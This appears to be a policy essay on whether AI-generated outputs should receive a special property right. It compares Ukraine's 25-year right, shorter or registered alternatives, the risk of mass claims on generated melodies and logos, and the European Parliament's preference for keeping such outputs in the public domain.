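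In 2024 Ukraine's intellectual property office registered three books with AI-generated pictures: a collection called "Easter cards", a children's book and a book of poems. The Chambers article takes these registrations as proof that the new right works. But The IPKat explains that the registration procedure doesn't cover the new right, and that the editor of "Easter cards" registered her copyright in a collection. Her registration therefore resembles the one for *Zarya of the Dawn*. Shtefan knew of no case in which anyone had applied the right, and *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues, 2026) reports no landmark Ukrainian copyright decisions on AI. Ukraine has been at war for as long as the right has existed, and disputes take years to reach a court, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that businesses don't want the right.

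### Who should hold a new right

In *Copyleft for Alleviating AIGC Copyright Dilemma*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) considered what would happen if each of three groups owned AI outputs. If the people whose work trained the model owned them, artists would share in the income, but nobody could trace which of billions of works had shaped a particular picture, and lawsuits would multiply. If developers owned them, they would have more money for better models, but users would resent paying to create someone else's property and would use AI less. If users owned them, they would work harder on their prompts, but another user might receive a similar output without knowing that somebody already owned it. Guo and colleagues also feared that registration offices would receive more applications than they could handle.

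This argument was not based on data, and competition has weakened the second case. Developers' terms already pass any rights to the user, because customers want to own what they pay for. But whether to pay artists remains unsettled. In the British consultation, many respondents wanted creators to have a share of the rights in outputs from models trained on their work.

Guo and colleagues concluded that no owner was ideal and proposed copyleft, a kind of license common in free software that lets anyone use and change a work if they pass on the same freedom. But people could ignore such a license on an unowned output, as they can with the license on the Stanford researchers' examples. Copyleft would therefore need both a property right in outputs and a rule requiring every owner to share.

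Their survey of 211 participants found little agreement. Similar numbers thought the user, the developer, van Gogh or Leonardo should own an AI-generated Mona Lisa in van Gogh's style.

### Claiming expression in bulk

One problem with any automatic right is the number of outputs it could cover. In 2020 Damien Riehl, a lawyer and programmer, and Noah Rubin wrote a program to generate every 12-note melody that uses only eight pitches. There are 8¹² of these, or about 68.7 billion, and a computer that makes 300,000 a second can generate them all in less than three days. Riehl and Rubin gave the melodies to the public so that songwriters accused of copying could point to them. Under an automatic right like Ukraine's, someone could use the same method to try to own every melody that nobody had written before.

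Broader rights make this easier. If a claim to one melody also covers every melody that differs from it by a single note, it covers 84 more, because each of the 12 notes could change to any of seven others. The claimant might then need to claim only about 810 million melodies to cover them all.

Nobody could do the same with longer works. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ ten-word sequences, far more than any computer could write down. For pictures and text, a claimant would have to guess what other people are likely to make, such as logos for bakeries. A baker who copied nothing should win in court, but she may pay the claimant rather than prove where her logo came from. Elmahjub warns more generally that copyright in raw outputs would enclose the digital commons, the stock of material that anyone may build on.

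Suppose a claimant generates a million logos for a tenth of a cent each and posts them online. Every year, one in 50,000 resembles a business's logo closely enough that the business pays $500 to avoid a dispute. That is 20 payments, or $10,000 a year. The table leaves out interest and the cost of sending letters.

| Design of the right | Claimant's cost | Income over the term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
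| Automatic, 25 years | $1,000 | $250,000 | $249,000 profit |
| Automatic, 3 years | $1,000 | $30,000 | $29,000 profit |
| $1 fee per logo, 25 years | $1,001,000 | $250,000 | $751,000 loss |
| $1 fee per logo, 3 years | $1,001,000 | $30,000 | $971,000 loss |

A shorter term makes the scheme less profitable, but even a tiny fee for each registration ends it. The claimant could try to avoid most of the fees by waiting until a business publishes a similar logo and then registering only the one that matches. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the right to copies made after registration.

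A registration requirement is possible only because this would be a new right outside copyright. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make foreign authors' copyright depend on formalities such as registration.

### Narrower, shorter or registered

Several scholars have proposed smaller rights than Ukraine's. Shtefan cites one proposal for a two-year term and another for a three-year term that protects only against literal copying. Respondents to the British consultation suggested terms of 2 to 10 years, sometimes with a related right like the one for sound recordings. Shtefan herself would require registration and grant a five-year term, renewable once. The holder would mark the output with a circled letter A, and anyone could adapt it freely. The next table compares the main designs.

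| Design | Holder | What it covers | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| British rule | Whoever made the arrangements | Copying and adaptation | 50 years |
| Ukrainian right | Program owner or user | Copying and adaptation | 25 years |
| Short related right | Probably whoever paid for the output | Literal copying | 2 to 10 years |
| Registered right | Whoever registers | Literal copying | 5 years, renewable once |
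| Public domain | Nobody | Nothing | None |

A right against only literal copying would remove most of the danger to later creators, since a baker whose logo resembles a claimant's would not infringe it. It would stop a copyist from republishing the expert-checked mushroom guide word for word, but not from having a model reword it. It would not help the cereal company, because a toy maker who turns a generated mascot into a doll is adapting it rather than copying it literally. AI makes this narrow right easy to avoid, but a right broad enough to stop rewording would let mass claimants threaten many more people. The narrow right would be most useful for software, because a rewritten program still needs testing before anyone can rely on it.

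The length of the term matters less to most sellers than the proposals suggest. Without copyists, the checked mushroom guide would earn back its cost in just over four months, so two years would be plenty. Shtefan thinks two or three years would be too short to attract holders, but she gives a good reason for a term far below 25 years. A 25-year term would have suited the AI-generated portrait in the style of Rembrandt that a team took 18 months to produce in 2016, but models now produce hundreds of pictures a minute.

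The stronger argument against a very short term is that people would hide their use of AI to get full copyright instead. Without any right in AI outputs, the illustrator who weighed whether to tell her client would gain by hiding her use of AI if the chance of discovery was below 16%. If the client would pay $5 more for a picture with a two-year right and $15 more for one with a five-year right, that threshold would fall to 13.5% and 8.5% respectively. Registration would also make lying riskier for her, because the record would show that she had declared the picture AI-generated. But a five-year right can't remove the temptation as long as copyright in a hand-drawn picture lasts for the artist's lifetime plus 70 years.

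Registration fees deter people from claiming things they don't expect to sell, but a $1,000 fee wouldn't deter the publisher of the $200 guide, which is cheap to make but popular. A year of exclusivity was worth an extra $45,000 to that publisher. Unless rivals generated their own guides, the law would be protecting an output that didn't need protection.

A test based on investment would be more precise. Mayidanyk, in *Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right*, treats protecting substantial investment as the only justification for a special right, and finds the criteria for such investment unclear in the draft of Ukraine's law. The final law has no such test, so a picture that cost a cent to generate gets the same 25 years of protection as a software library that cost $30,000 in computing. *Judicial Responses to AI-Generated Works* (2025) notes that some scholars would model the right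 on database protection, which requires investment. A high threshold, such as $10,000 per output documented with receipts, would exclude nearly all pictures and product descriptions. It would also favor large companies and give applicants a reason to inflate their costs, for example by running an agent longer than the task needed.

British respondents also suggested requiring holders of the right to disclose which works a model used in creating the output. Users could do this only if the developer published the information. That would put pressure on developers who wanted their customers to have the right, but developers whose customers don't need ownership could ignore the rule.

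### Keeping outputs in the public domain

The European Parliament prefers to give no right at all. In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a nonbinding resolution of March 10, members insisted that content made entirely by AI should stay ineligible for copyright unless it meets the usual criteria, and that its public domain status should be clear. They passed it by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. A study Nicola Lucchi wrote for the Parliament had advised against a special (sui generis) right because it might undermine the coherence of copyright, according to The Global Legal Post's *‘Blistering’ EU report calls for copyright reform*.

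The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) responds to many of the resolution's paragraphs, but not the one on ownership. The Commission's planned review of copyright law could reopen the question.

Legal theory gives some support to the Parliament's position. Elmahjub argues that the public domain is the normal state of intellectual creations, so people who want a right in raw outputs have to show that it would benefit the public. If raw outputs stayed in the public domain, a teacher could reuse any AI-generated picture without asking permission, and in most countries publishers and developers would carry on much as they do now.

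The public domain's one practical weakness is that the teacher can't tell a picture is free to use unless someone has labeled it. In its resolution, the Parliament asks for clear labels on purely AI-generated content, which would help, but it proposes no penalty for false claims of copyright. Protecting the public domain would require both labels and penalties. A legislature could also void contract terms that forbid the public to copy published AI outputs. That would stop sellers from recreating a property right by contract, but it might also weaken developers' bans on distillation.

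Other governments have not settled on a special right. India has a rule like Britain's, which names as author the person who causes a computer-generated work to be created, but Indian courts have hardly tested it. In December 2025, an Indian government committee published a working paper on training and left the ownership of outputs for a second part. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs applied ordinary copyright in its 2024 guidance, considering how detailed a person's instructions were and how many attempts they made. WIPO asked in a 2020 issues paper whether AI outputs needed a special right, perhaps with a shorter term, and its member states have not agreed on an answer.

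The European Parliament warns in its resolution that companies could exploit differences between countries' rules. The IPKat expects Ukraine to have to amend Article 33 before it can join the European Union. Until then, a generated picture can be free to copy in Poland but owned in Ukraine, and a publisher that sells in both countries has to treat it as owned or leave it out of the Ukrainian edition.
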